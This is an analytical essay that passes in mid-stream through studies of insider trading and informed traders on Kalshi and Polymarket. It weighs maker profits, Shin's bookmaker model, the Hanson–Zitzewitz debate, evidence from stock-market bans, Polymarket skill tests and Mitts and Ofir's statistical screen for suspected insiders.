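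Bartlett and O'Hara read Kalshi's rule against trading with access to non-public information as covering the fraternity members. A rule that requires a breach of duty might not cover them, since the family may have shared its plans freely.

A similar market on the actor Mark Wahlberg had no known leak. It opened at about 77 cents and stayed near that level until the day of the game, when traders realized he wasn't there and the price collapsed. He had attended in 2017, 2019 and 2022, and Bartlett and O'Hara suggest that people found this on Google and mistook it for an advantage. Takers bought YES 58.9% of the time, at an average of 29 cents, and makers earned $1.18 million. Makers earned far more in this market than in the one with a leak, though it was also much busier.

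The third market was on whether Netflix would say "Warner Bros" on its earnings call of January 20, 2026. About three minutes in, the co-chief executive Ted Sarandos mentioned the planned purchase of "Warner Brothers", and the YES price jumped to about 90 cents. Kalshi's rules required the exact phrase "Warner Bros". Over the next 40 minutes, takers who noticed this bought 210,000 NO contracts, while others bought 71,000 YES. The YES price fell below 40 cents and makers lost $85,407, which wiped out the small profit they had made before the call.

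In that account, the NO buyers had read the rules carefully and were listening to a public call, so even a perfectly enforced ban on insider trading would not have helped the makers.

### Following the money

Adding up every single-name market that had paid out gives the following totals, before fees.

| How the market ended | Takers who bought YES | Takers who bought NO | Makers |
|---|---|---|---|
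| NO | lost $18.2 million | won $12.0 million | won $6.3 million |
| YES | won $8.3 million | lost $6.7 million | lost $1.7 million |

Takers who chose the wrong side lost $24.9 million. About 82% of that ($20.3 million) went to takers who chose the right side, and about 18% ($4.6 million) went to makers.

Bartlett and O'Hara describe the losses as a behavioral tax that pays for the adverse flow from takers on the right side. But the $20.3 million is only an upper limit on what informed takers won. If everyone in a market chose sides by tossing a coin, half would end up on the right side, and the table would still show large winnings.

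The average single-name taker lost 1.91 cents per contract. Suppose, for illustration, that one contract in twenty went to an informed taker who made 40 cents on it. Those gains come to 2 cents per contract across all takers, so takers must have lost an average of about 4.1 cents on each of the other nineteen. Casual bettors would then be paying slightly more to informed traders than to makers. Bartlett and O'Hara quote a *Wall Street Journal* finding that the average YES bettor lost roughly 11% of the stake across more than 35,000 markets on what people would say.

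Insiders can also cost casual bettors money without costing makers anything. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) analyses contracts whose payout depends on an asset's market price. A manipulator who holds such a contract can buy the asset just before the deadline to push its price past the contract's threshold. An ordinary buyer of the same contract wins only if somebody else happens to buy the asset at the right moment. In the model, the prediction-market maker charges no spread and loses nothing, while the ordinary buyer bears the loss, so a study of makers' profits alone would miss the harm.

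### How far to trust the profit figures

The Wahlberg market produced about a quarter of all the money that makers earned in single-name markets. Without it, their average profit would fall from 1.91 cents to somewhere between 1.4 and 1.7, depending on how many of the Super Bowl contracts were on Wahlberg. That is still well above the 0.82 cents they earned in broad-based markets. But half of the single-name markets earned their makers less than $5 in total, so the average depends heavily on a few big events.

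Bartlett and O'Hara's calculation assumes that makers hold every contract until it pays out. A maker who sells YES at 60 cents and buys it back at 40 earns 20 cents, but the calculation counts 60 if the event doesn't happen. Their data suggest this matters little on Polymarket, where makers held 95% of their volume to the end even in crypto price markets, but nobody outside Kalshi can check whether its makers do the same.

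They also left out fees. Since April 2025, Kalshi has charged makers between 0.02 and 0.44 cents per contract in some markets. The top rate would take about a quarter of the profit in single-name markets and more than half of it in broad-based ones.

The spread data are the weakest part of the evidence. Kalshi published usable hourly quotes for only about 7% of the trades in the sample, mostly in larger markets, and a quote can be nearly an hour old by the time of the trade. Spreads in the two groups don't differ significantly when all the available quotes are used. The single-name spread is wider only when the comparison is limited to trades within a few minutes of a quote. The profit figures don't depend on these quotes.

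The sample also has a gap that better quotes wouldn't close, because it contains only markets in which somebody traded. If makers were so afraid of insiders in some markets that they never posted offers, those markets would be missing, and the makers who did post would look more comfortable than makers in general.

### Why nobody competes the profit away

If YES is overpriced, a trader could sell it in every single-name market. Bartlett and O'Hara calculate that this would have earned $9.9 million before fees, more than twice what makers earned by trading both sides. But the results would have varied more than three times as much from market to market, and the event happened in all of the worst-performing fifth of markets.

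Makers who also buy YES have some protection against this. They buy it cheaply from takers who wrongly bet on NO, and those contracts pay off in the same markets where their sales of YES lose money. A trader who sells YES to correct the overpricing has to give up that protection and sell to everyone who knows the event is coming. The overpricing can therefore persist even when traders notice it.

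Makers can also watch for one-sided trading, which sometimes precedes losses. Bartlett and O'Hara divided trading at prices between 30 and 70 cents into blocks of $500 and measured how one-sided the previous 20 blocks had been. In single-name markets, makers usually earned $36 to $46 on the next block, but they lost $12 on average after the most one-sided fifth of trading. In broad-based markets, one-sided trading did not predict makers' results, probably because a run of buying on a Bitcoin contract follows the latest move in Bitcoin, which can reverse.

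A maker who withdraws offers when trading becomes one-sided avoids some of these losses, but a casual bettor who arrives then gets a worse price. In *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets*, Dalen (2026) expects professional makers to narrow spreads on average, with slower customers getting little of the benefit when news breaks. This remains a hypothesis because the supporting numbers come from simulated data designed to contain such effects. Dalen also notes that public data can't cleanly separate informed traders' gains from those of other traders.

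### Shin's bookmaker

In the early 1990s, the economist Hyun Song Shin worked out the conditions under which insiders would cause a betting market to close. In Shin (1991), *Optimal Betting Odds against Insider Traders*, a monopoly bookmaker sets the odds on a two-sided contest. A fraction z of the money belongs to insiders who know the winner. The other bettors' estimates of the chance of winning are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, whatever the true chance, and each bets only if the odds look good enough.

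The formulas in Whelan (2023), *How Does Inside Information Affect Sports Betting Odds?*, give the bookmaker's best price for a side with chance p as

√(p / (1 − z))

if running costs are zero. With no insiders and an even contest, he charges 71 cents for each side of a bet that pays $1. As z rises he charges more, and at z = 50% the price reaches $1 and nobody but an insider would bet. For a favorite with an 80% chance, the limit is 20%. In general he can't profit from bets on a side once z reaches 1 − p.

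Shin's model also produces a longshot bias because its prices are proportional to the square roots of the probabilities. If one side has an 80% chance and the other 20%, the first price should be four times the second, but in the model it is only twice as high. Many later writers took this as evidence that insiders cause the bias. Whelan points out that z, the share of insiders, drops out when one price is divided by the other, so insiders make both bets worse in the same proportion. The bias comes from disagreement among the other bettors, which makes people who bet on longshots less sensitive to a bad price.

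Whelan's more important change is to assume that ordinary bettors know roughly how likely each outcome is. If their opinions had nothing to do with the truth, they would lose so much that a bookmaker could survive many insiders. Whelan instead assumes that opinions are spread evenly within six percentage points of the true chance. With running costs of 2% of stakes and an even contest, his formulas imply a price of about 53.5 cents a side, and the bookmaker can't make a profit once insiders hold more than about 2% of the money.

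The 2% limit is a share of the available money, so it can't be compared directly with the 6% calculated for Kalshi. At 53.5 cents, every insider wants to bet but only about 40% of ordinary bettors do, so insiders with 2% of the available money place about 5% of the bets.

In this model, a market can sustain fewer insiders when its ordinary customers are better informed. Makers in Kalshi's single-name markets can tolerate more insiders because their ordinary customers overpay. If those customers became as well calibrated as the ones in broad-based markets, makers would have to rely on the 3-cent spread, which would cover the losses from very few insiders.

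Shin's bookmaker differs from a maker on an exchange in two ways that partly offset each other. He has no competitors, so he can charge everyone more, which no single maker on Kalshi can do. But he fixes his odds before any bets arrive, while makers can change their prices after each trade. Whelan (2024), in *On Estimates of Insider Trading in Sports Betting*, adds that real bookmakers accept only small bets while they are still working out the odds. They can also turn away customers who keep winning, so insiders threaten them less than they threaten exchange makers.

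In *Measuring the Incidence of Insider Trading in a Market for State-Contingent Claims*, Shin (1993) tried to estimate the number of insiders in horse racing from the spread. Later researchers turned the idea into a formula for single events, but Whelan shows that it mostly measures the bookmaker's margin. For an even contest with a 5% margin, the formula gives an estimate of 5% insiders even if there are none, because it assumes that the bookmaker makes no profit and so must be losing the margin to insiders. Across 84,230 soccer matches, the estimates and the margins had a correlation of 0.99. On Kalshi, the method would instead underestimate insider trading, since spreads on single-name markets are only slightly wider than on other markets, although their takers seem to know much more.

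### Hanson against Zitzewitz

Robin Hanson wants insiders to trade so that prices are more accurate. In 2024 he said exchanges should allow it "even if that discourages other people from betting", as quoted in the 2026 essay *Prediction markets have an inescapable insider trading problem*. Eric Zitzewitz argues that fear of insiders drives away the traders who supply liquidity, meaning those whose offers let others trade easily. If they leave, an insider has few people to trade with, and the price may reveal less of his information.

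Hanson and Zitzewitz disagree partly about how a market responds when casual bettors leave. Kyle's model with a single insider, which fits secrets learned through a job, supports Hanson, because the price stays as accurate after they leave. The version of the model in which people pay for their information supports Zitzewitz, because some informed traders leave too. A ban could help accuracy in a market on the next inflation figure and harm it in a market on a celebrity wedding.

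The Kalshi results count against the simplest version of Zitzewitz's worry. Single-name trading grew from 0.3 million contracts a month to more than 80 million in about two and a half years, and makers kept earning one to three cents per contract. Bartlett and O'Hara conclude that the usual market-quality argument for punishing insiders is weaker there than in the stock market. They don't extend this conclusion to fairness, since casual bettors still pay for the insiders' profits.

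Citadel Securities, IMC and Hudson River Trading, which are major market makers in stocks, weren't making markets on Kalshi during the study period. One reason was that they had no way to hedge a position, according to Bloomberg reporting that Bartlett and O'Hara cite. This is different from fear of insiders but related to it, because a firm that could hedge would lose less when an insider traded with it. Kalshi has said that only about 5% of matched trades involve the big institutional makers and that more than 2,000 smaller ones supply the rest.

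*Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* (2026) offers some support for Hanson with a simulation in which makers' profits tended to rise as the market became better informed. When few traders were informed, prices drifted far from their true value and then snapped back, causing losses for makers who couldn't close their positions in time. The result may not carry over to Kalshi, where makers mostly don't try to close their positions early and a contract's price always ends at $0 or $1.

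### What happened when stock markets enforced a ban

Stock markets have a longer history of insider trading bans than prediction markets, and many countries introduced theirs at different times, so researchers can compare the results. *The World Price of Insider Trading* (Bhattacharya and Daouk, 2002) found that 87 of the 103 countries with stock markets had laws against insider trading, but only 38 had ever prosecuted anyone. The cost of equity, the return that investors demand for holding a country's shares, didn't change when a country passed a law but fell significantly after the first prosecution.

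This fits Zitzewitz's view, since investors who fear insiders less should accept a lower return. But it is not direct evidence about accuracy, and prediction markets have no cost of equity because nobody raises money by listing a contract. The nearest equivalent would be makers demanding a lower return.

The same two economists, Bhattacharya and Daouk, later found that an unenforced law can be worse than no law. *When No Law is Better Than a Good Law* (2009) reports that the cost of equity rose when emerging markets banned insider trading but didn't enforce the ban, while developed countries showed no such effect. They argue that honest insiders obey the law and stop trading, so the others face less competition, earn more and find it worth paying for better information.

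In the earlier example, with σu at 10,000 contracts, three people who know a contract's value take $867 in total from casual bettors, and their trades remove three quarters of the uncertainty. If a ban deters two of them, the remaining one takes $1,000 and removes only half of the uncertainty, so casual bettors lose more and the forecast is worse. This could happen on a prediction market whose rules deter employees with careers to lose but can't be enforced against people who trade through anonymous wallets.

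Research on the accuracy of share prices is more mixed. Beny (2004), in *A Comparative Empirical Investigation of Agency and Market Theories of Insider Trading*, found that countries with stricter laws and enforcement generally had more accurate share prices and more liquid markets. But countries with strict insider trading laws also tend to have better courts and accounting rules, which may explain some of the difference.

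*Insider Trading Laws and Stock Price Informativeness* compares share prices in 48 countries from 1980 to 2003, before and after the first enforcement of insider trading laws. In developed markets, prices came to contain more information about individual companies. In emerging markets, the amount of information did not change significantly, because insiders had been an important source of it and their contribution largely disappeared. The study infers this information from how much a share moves independently of the rest of the market, but such moves can also reflect noise.

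One possible reason for the difference is that in rich countries other people replace insiders as a source of information. Bhattacharya and Daouk cite research showing that more analysts follow companies after a country enforces its ban, though that study found the effect especially in emerging markets, which complicates this explanation. On prediction markets, analysts could replace an insider who knows a company's sales or the next inflation figure, but it's hard to see who could replace the soldier who knows about a raid.

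### Whether casual bettors will go on paying

Makers' profits in single-name markets depend on customers continuing to overpay for YES. So far customers' results have worsened, though they might still learn not to overpay. Through 2023 and 2024, single-name takers picked the wrong side about as often as expected from how often they bought YES and how often events happened. By early 2026, makers were winning 10 to 18 percentage points more often than expected on that basis. Bartlett and O'Hara suggest that growth brought in optimistic bettors faster than it brought in people with money to bet against them. If so, the pattern depends on new bettors arriving and could weaken when growth slows, even if no individual bettor learns anything.

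The essay that quotes Hanson raises the other possibility, that casual bettors leave because the market looks rigged. Its author predicted in February 2026 that scandals would push platforms to tighten surveillance before this happened, but also warned that shutting out all informed traders would leave prices that reflect only the crowd's mood.

The Kalshi data end on March 11, 2026, which is too early to show how bettors react to scandal. Kalshi had announced its first penalties only two weeks before, and prosecutors didn't charge Van Dyke until April. Most of the period also predates the wide publicity about insiders, so many of the people who lost to insiders probably didn't know they were trading. Customers who do know may behave differently, and some may even be attracted by the chance to copy insiders' trades.

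The data also do not show what makers or casual bettors would have earned without insiders. Makers did better in single-name markets than in broad-based ones, but customers also made bigger mistakes there, and makers might have earned even more without insiders. With enough competition among makers, casual bettors would have received some of that extra money through lower prices for YES contracts.

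## How much of the accuracy comes from a few skilled traders

Polymarket's trading records identify accounts, unlike Kalshi's public data, so researchers can use them to estimate how many traders are well informed. *Prediction Market Accuracy: Crowd Wisdom or Informed Minority?*, an April 2026 working paper by four economists, uses these records to challenge the usual explanation that prediction markets work by pooling what a large crowd knows. It covers 1.72 million accounts, 98,906 events and $13.76 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post.

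Roberto Gomez-Cram writes in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that about 3% of accounts earn persistent profits and cause most of the movement in prices toward the right answer. The other accounts do most of the trading, but they don't make prices more accurate, and their losses fund the profits of the 3%. The evidence that some accounts are skilled is fairly good, but the evidence for how much of the accuracy they produce is weaker.

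### Comparing an account with random copies of itself

A list of the most profitable accounts would mix skilled traders with people who made one lucky bet. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* describes how the team separated them by comparing each account with 10,000 random copies of itself. Each copy has the same markets, prices, trade sizes and times as the account, but for each event it randomly either keeps the direction of the trades or reverses all of them, so that every purchase becomes a sale. Trades on one event reverse together because they usually amount to one bet, as when someone buys both "Trump wins" and "Harris loses". An account counts as skilled if fewer than 5% of its copies made at least as much total profit as it did.

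Suppose a trader buys 100 contracts at 50 cents in each of ten events, winning or losing $50 each time. Nine wins bring a profit of $400. Only about 1% of the copies, which pick sides at random, do as well, so the account counts as skilled. With eight wins, 5.5% of the copies match it, and it counts as lucky. Over 100 events, 59 wins are enough to count as skilled.

Another trader also makes $400 over ten events, but by losing $10 on each of nine longshots and winning $490 on the tenth. Half of this trader's copies keep the big win, and all of those make at least $400, so the trader is far from the threshold.

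| Group | Share of accounts | Share of all gains |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled winners | 3.14% (54,477 accounts) | Just over 30%, together with market makers |
| Market makers, identified by how they trade | 0.1% | Included above |
| Lucky winners, in profit but not significantly | 29.0% | 69% |
| Unlucky losers | 61.4% | None |
| Unskilled losers, who did worse than 95% of their copies | 6.4% (110,703 accounts) | None |

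Most of the losers' money went to people whose profits could have been luck. On average, skilled accounts and market makers gained roughly four times as much as these people, who outnumbered them nine to one.

A "lucky" winner here is only one whose skill is unproven. Nobody who bets on four events or fewer can pass the test for skill, because chance alone produces four wins out of four one time in 16. The lucky winners therefore include traders who open an account to use one secret and never bet again, and the team screened for such accounts separately.

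It is also unclear what the 3.14% is a percentage of. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* describes a minimum of ten events per account, and LeCompte, in *Wisdom of a Few?*, describes a minimum of ten trades. But 54,477 is 3.14% of about 1.73 million, which is nearly every account in the data. The percentage therefore seems to include people who bet too rarely to meet either minimum, and the skilled share of regular traders is probably higher.

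### How solid the 3% is

The 3.14% of accounts classed as skilled doesn't prove that anyone is skilled, because a 5% threshold would pass about one in twenty traders who pick sides at random, if they bet often enough. A second test gives better evidence. The team identified skilled accounts using some of the events, then tested the same accounts on other events, which it had set aside at random. Of the accounts that passed on the first set of events, 44% passed again, compared with about 5% expected from luck alone and about 10% in a parallel test of mutual funds.

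Raw profit was a much worse guide to skill. According to The Jerusalem Post, only 12% of the biggest winners beat their random copies, and about 60% of the lucky winners lost money on the events set aside.

The test could make skill look more persistent than it is because events can share a cause. A bettor who backed Republicans in a dozen separate markets on election night in 2024 may have made only one good or lucky call, but the random split puts some of those wins in each half.

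The other problem is that the test can mistake luck for skill when a trader bets on near-certainties. Suppose a trader with no information buys 100 contracts at a fair price of 95 cents in each of 20 events. There is a 36% chance that all 20 pay, for a profit of $100. Reversing any of those bets turns a $5 gain into a $5 loss, so only about one in a million copies of the record with randomly reversed bets does as well, and the trader looks highly skilled. Splitting the events into two sets of ten gives the trader a 60% chance of passing in each set. If the calculation works as described, the test is well calibrated, as *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* says, for bets near 50 cents or for very long records, but not for short records of bets on favorites. Results broken down by price would show how much this matters.

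Other researchers have found less persistence. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, studied 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion and found that monthly performance was only modestly persistent. They caution that even this may come from sample selection, for example if losing traders quit and winners stayed. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the "smart money" accounts that other users like to copy. Their past profits may not continue, and people who copy them may not be able to earn the same profits. A random split of events shows whether an account was good at betting over the whole period, while a month-by-month comparison shows whether its edge lasted.

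### Whether the skilled accounts set the price

Gomez-Cram and colleagues found that the skilled minority's net buying predicts both the next price movement and the final outcome. Skilled accounts also tend to be the first to trade on news, and prices are closer to the eventual result when they make up more of the trading.

The evidence that these accounts' orders predict outcomes is convincing only for events that were not used to choose the accounts. The accounts were chosen because their bets won, so their orders in the events used to choose them are bound to predict the results. The last finding is a correlation, and it could arise if skilled traders prefer markets with good information.

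A smaller field experiment gives cleaner evidence. Bossaerts and colleagues tested Kyle's model on Almanis, a market on geopolitical and financial questions that ran for a year and a half and paid participants about £70,000 in total. Participants traded with a formula that raised the price as they bought, rather than with each other. Each started with 1,000 points. Moving a yes-or-no question from 50% to 80% took about 137 points, so traders usually had enough to push the price to the probability they believed was right.

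The price at which a trader stops buying is then a fair estimate of that trader's belief. For each trader, they fitted the equation

change the trader makes to the price = α + β × (price now − price where the trader last stopped)

If β is −1, the trader pushes the price all the way back to the old estimate, and if it is 0, the trader ignores the gap. Bossaerts and colleagues called traders with a significantly negative β price-sensitive. Kyle's informed trader behaves like this, but so does a stubborn trader with a wrong opinion, so the researchers still had to check whether these trades improved the forecast.

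To do that, they took the prices just before and just after each trade and calculated how often a market that ended in YES had a higher price than one that ended in NO. Price-sensitive traders' orders raised this figure, and their larger orders raised it more. Larger orders from everyone else lowered it. The same pattern appeared in data from four earlier studies in which scientists bet on whether published experiments would replicate. The measure depends only on the ranking of prices, so it would miss a general bias toward YES. But the result agrees with the one from Polymarket, and the method does not use profit.

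The minority on Almanis changed from market to market, however, because most traders were price-sensitive in only a few. In the replication markets, where scientists bet on their own field, a trader's behavior in one market did help to show whether they were informed in the others. Polymarket is closer to Almanis in this respect. Sports and politics each account for about 36% of the volume in the team's data, and crypto for 19%. Someone who follows basketball injury reports, a weather modeller and an official with inside information could all pass the copying test. No breakdown of the skilled accounts by subject is public, so the 3% may consist of many small groups, each well informed about one subject.

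### Making money without a better forecast

Joshua Della Vedova divides trading skill into picking the right side and getting a good price. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* reproduces the main results of his paper, which covers 222 million trades. Ordinary customers picked the winning side 51.3% of the time but lost money. Automated traders picked it 49.9% of the time but made $133 million, and were the only group to profit. Among human traders, skill at picking sides was almost unrelated to skill at getting a good price.

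The explanation is the price each group paid. Someone who buys at 50 cents and is right gains 50 cents, but someone who buys the same contract at 85 cents gains only 15. Casual customers bought about three days before the outcome on average, often after the price had moved, while the automated traders bought more than eight days before. Della Vedova attributes roughly 70% of the automated traders' advantage to timing and the rest to factors such as collecting the spread instead of paying it.

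The accuracy figures are weaker evidence of skill than they seem, because anyone can get a high win rate by buying favorites. Contracts priced at 85 cents should win 85% of the time. Buying early isn't profitable in itself. If prices are calibrated, a contract bought at 50 cents eight days ahead and one bought at 85 cents three days ahead both break even on average.

The automated traders must therefore have earned the spread or bought underpriced contracts. Kyle's informed trader buys underpriced contracts before others notice, so part of what Della Vedova calls timing might be information. He concedes that the division between the two depends on which price counts as fair, and he finds that the usual choice, the volume-weighted average price, creates a false link between them.

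Akey and colleagues likewise found that the successful traders in their data posted offers and waited, while the unsuccessful ones accepted offers already in the book. About one in five losing traders had picked the right side, according to zhuanfeng's *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (2026), a personal summary of their paper. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found, in data from the same project, that losers also overpaid for longshots.

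Some traders profit without predicting the event. Polymarket's arbitrageurs made $40 million in a year from contracts whose prices didn't add up, and the biggest of their accounts appear to be bots, according to DL News' *Polymarket users lost millions of dollars to 'bot-like' bettors*. The simplest such trade is buying YES and NO together for 95 cents. These trades keep related prices consistent, but they can't correct a wrong forecast.

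Other traders rely on the general fact that people overpay for bets on exciting outcomes. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, put $440,000 into bets against events he considered wildly unlikely and made $70,000, or 16%, according to The Jerusalem Post. If enough traders do this, longshot prices become more accurate, even though none of these traders has learned anything new about the events themselves.

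Gu (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, works out how forecasting and profit are related on exchanges with order books. Gu proves that for any scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts, some way of betting makes money on average whenever the forecast beats the price and enough contracts are on offer. For the Brier score the algebra is short. Let t be the true chance, q the price and p a trader's own forecast. A trader who buys 2(p − q) contracts at q expects to make

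2(p − q)(t − q) = [(q − t)² − (p − t)²] + (p − q)²

The part in square brackets is the amount by which the trader's forecast beats the price. The last term can't be negative, so the trader can also profit with a forecast that is worse than the price. Suppose the price is 50 cents, the trader believes the probability is 80%, and the true probability is 62%. The price is closer to the truth, but the trader buys 0.6 contracts and makes 7.2 cents on average, because 62 is above 50. If the trader kept buying until the price reached 80 cents, the price would become a worse forecast.

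Gu also tested betting rules on thousands of forecasts by AI models. Only rules of this type reliably turned accuracy into profit, so a good forecaster who bets differently may make no profit.

These studies therefore use "skill" for several different things, and each measure lets in some traders without a better forecast.

| Study | What marks a skilled trader | Who else can qualify |
|---|---|---|
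| Gomez-Cram and colleagues | A profit that random copies rarely match | Patient traders who earn the spread; lucky buyers of favorites |
| Akey and colleagues | A high total profit, and whether it continues | Someone with one large lucky win |
| Della Vedova | Picking the winning side, scored apart from the price paid | Anyone who buys favorites late |
| Bossaerts and colleagues | Pushing the price back toward an earlier estimate | Stubborn traders with wrong opinions |

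Fan and colleagues point out that none of the Polymarket studies separates traders who know that an event will happen from traders who know when it will happen. On contracts with a deadline, knowing when can be worth more.

### Large winners and large stakes

Newspapers have mostly reported how few people make money. Akey and colleagues found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. Edelstein (2026), in *Study*, reports that an earlier version of the paper gave 84%. About 69% of the 2.4 million users lost money, so the top 1% of profitable users is only about 7,000 accounts, far fewer than the 54,477 that passed the copying test.

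Stakes are just as unequal. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026), which covers 3.1 million Polymarket wallets, found that the top 1% accounted for 79.2% of the money traders put in. Almost half of the two million wallets active since early 2025 won or lost less than $10, according to The Edge Singapore. With stakes this uneven, a few accounts would take most of the profits even if every trader picked sides by tossing a coin. The concentration of profits is therefore poor evidence of skill. The comparison with random copies is much better evidence because it keeps each account's stakes the same.

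Brown (2026), in *Polymarket Losers Are Discovering an Age-Old Truth*, calls the widely quoted figures on Polymarket losses accurate but meaningless, because similar figures are normal in betting and amateur trading. In 2015, 1.3% of daily fantasy sports players took 91% of the profits, and 97% of Brazilian amateurs who traded futures for more than 300 days lost money. The version of his column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) also cites a *Washington Post* analysis in which Polymarket users lost at about the same rate as British people betting on sports online. Brown's examples are a good reply to anyone who takes the losses as a sign that Polymarket is rigged, but they don't show whose orders make its prices accurate.

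Account counts are imprecise because one person may use several wallets and several people may share one, as Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe note. A skilled trader with ten wallets counts ten times, or not at all if each wallet's record is too short to qualify as skilled. Trading volume is also unreliable. Bloomberg Government's *Polymarket Volume Inflated by 'Artificial' Activity, Study Finds* (2025) reports that Columbia University researchers estimated that artificial trades, in which users rapidly buy and sell the same contracts, made up an average of 25% of Polymarket's trading over three years. The claim that the uninformed majority does most of the trading may rest partly on these artificial trades.

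### What the other 97% are for

Three percent of Polymarket's accounts is still a large group, more than ten times the 5,000 traders that PredictIt could once admit to a single contract. The percentage is small partly because so many people have tried the site with a few dollars. If another million did the same, the percentage would fall further, but the same traders would still set the prices.

Siemroth's 2014 theory explains how a handful of rich traders could make a forecast accurate, even if none of them is an insider. People with more money to bet gain more from research, so they do more of it, and they can also move the price further. The theory doesn't fit every subject. In Le's Kalshi data, larger political trades took place at less accurate prices than small ones.

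Many enthusiasts instead believe that more bettors make markets more accurate, and one writing in the magazine Asterisk (2026) holds that both theory and practice show this. This is compatible with the Polymarket results if most bettors contribute money rather than information. Gomez-Cram and colleagues found that the majority's orders reveal very little, but they didn't measure how many of the skilled traders would stay if there were nobody to win money from. In the version of Kyle's model where traders pay for information, some of them would leave.

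An exchange that wanted only informed traders would also struggle to identify them in advance. More than half of the accounts that passed the copying test on one set of events failed it on the other, and a newcomer who knows a lot about one hockey team has no trading record. A market avoids this problem because its operator doesn't need to know who has the information. Bossaerts and colleagues see this as an under-discussed advantage over other ways of combining forecasts.

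Kalshi's heaviest traders look like a skilled minority. In the 2024 election markets, most of the volume from customers with more than 100 trades came from people who traded both sides and showed no partisan lean, according to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*. But Kalshi's price moved closely with prices on Polymarket, Betfair and bookmakers' sites, so its traders may have worked out the odds themselves or copied them from another site.

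## What suspected insiders earn and what they add to prices

The copying test can't identify a trader who opens an account, trades on one secret and leaves. Researchers look for these traders by flagging suspicious trades that resemble an insider's, such as a large and uncharacteristic bet placed shortly before the news. This method can't show whether the traders knew the outcome, or how they knew it.

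### Five signals in the trading record

Mitts and Ofir ran the largest search of this kind, covering more than 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each wallet separately for each market, because a trader may have inside information about one event but not another. Five signals raise the score, but innocent traders can produce all five.

| Signal | What raises the score | Who else does this |
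|---|---|---|
| Bet size across traders | A bet much larger than other people's | Rich enthusiasts, trading firms |
| Bet size against the trader's own habit | A bet much larger than the wallet's usual ones | Anyone who feels unusually sure |
| Profitability | The bet made money | Lucky bettors |
| Timing | The bet came shortly before the event | People reacting to public signs |
| Direction | The wallet bet on one side only | Most casual bettors |

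The screen flagged 210,718 pairs, which had a win rate of 69.9% and about $143 million in what Mitts and Ofir call anomalous profit. That is an average of roughly $680 per pair, compared with the $553,000 that one wallet made on the Iran strike. Profits from the best-known episodes, on Iran, Google's search rankings and the capture of Maduro, add up to less than $3 million, or about 2% of the total, and the only evidence of insider trading for the rest is that the screen flagged it.

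Suspected insiders may have earned more than $143 million or much less. Mitts and Ofir think the figure is almost certainly too low, because the screen covers only purchases, excludes positions under $500 and misses insiders who keep their bets small. But the total also includes the profits of any lucky winners on the list who had no private information.

Mitts also uses a broad definition of private information. In the Columbia Law School interview *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, he counts the state-by-state models that some traders built before the 2024 presidential election as nonpublic information, since nobody else had them. Those traders were informed but weren't insiders. He calls the method "just a statistical screen" and says most informed trading is very difficult or impossible to detect.

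The data contain nearly 50,000 wallets, with an average of more than four flagged pairs each. An insider could use one secret to bet on several contracts, but a wallet flagged repeatedly on unrelated events more likely belongs to a good analyst or a heavy bettor than to an insider.

### Counting wins among bets chosen for winning

Because profit is one of the five signals, the screen is more likely to flag bets that won. Suppose 1,000 people each stake $1,000 at 50 cents on events they know nothing about, and 500 double their money while 500 lose it. The screen flags all the winners, along with 215 losers who score highly on size, timing and direction. Of the 715 flagged bets, 500 won, or 69.9%, and the flagged bettors made a combined $285,000, even though the 1,000 people as a group broke even.

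The traders Mitts and Ofir flagged may have done well for better reasons than this, but we can't tell from their win rate. The win rate is also hard to interpret without the prices they paid, since anyone can win 70% of the time by buying favorites at 70 cents.

To check that the result wasn't luck, Mitts and Ofir used a permutation test, which shuffles the data many times and records the win rate in each shuffled copy. The real win rate was more than 60 standard deviations above the shuffled ones. Selecting winners can produce a gap that large, even though pure chance can't. If researchers flag the pairs first and shuffle the results afterwards, the shuffled copies contain no preference for winners, and the 715 uninformed bettors above would appear to beat chance by more than ten standard deviations. A fair test shuffles the results first and then runs the whole screen, including the profit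 signal, on every copy.

A gap of 60 standard deviations may also be smaller than it sounds. If the 210,718 bets were independent and at even odds, one standard deviation of the win rate would be 0.11 percentage points, so 60 would be about 6.5 points. But the bets aren't independent, since everyone who backed the same outcome in an election won or lost together.

Mitts and Ofir acknowledge that a profitable trade may be a hedge or one part of a losing strategy, and that they may have found unlikely coincidences. *ForesightFlow* adds that nobody can know a trade's profit, or how close to the market's end it was made, until the market is over. A more convincing screen would use only what was visible when the trader placed the bet, and then compare the flagged bets' win rate with their prices.

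### Four suspicious episodes

The blockchain analytics firm Bubblemaps flagged the six new wallets that made $1.2 million betting on the February 2026 strike on Iran, according to Quartz. Quartz also reports more than $529 million in trading on contracts about the timing of strikes and the fate of Iran's supreme leader.

In a crowd that size, some people will guess the right day. Many had already guessed wrong. Fan and colleagues report that a contract on a strike by January 31 reached 78 cents in mid-January and then paid nothing. A day before the strike, the February 28 contract was down to 7 cents. It was back up to 17 cents when the wallet that made $553,000 placed its first trade, so other people had started buying before then. They may have been insiders or noticed something in public. No public evidence ties the wallets to anyone who knew the plans.

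The Google episode concerns Year in Search, the company's annual ranking of popular searches. According to Dubach, in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*, an account won 22 of 23 bets on it and turned $3 million into $4.15 million in under 24 hours. The size of the stake is more telling than the number of wins, because bets on a ranking overlap. Only one name can come first, so someone who bets against twenty candidates for first place wins at least nineteen times. But few people would risk $3 million on an unpublished ranking for a 38% return without a strong reason for confidence. Prosecutors have since charged a Google employee over bets on search data, so a court may examine evidence beyond the trading record.

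Mitts and Ofir also describe a trader who appeared to know in advance about the launch of OpenAI's web browser. Many employees know a launch date before the public does, and any of them could pass it on. But outsiders also look for hints of coming products, and one who guessed the launch week correctly would have the same trading record as someone who traded on a leak.

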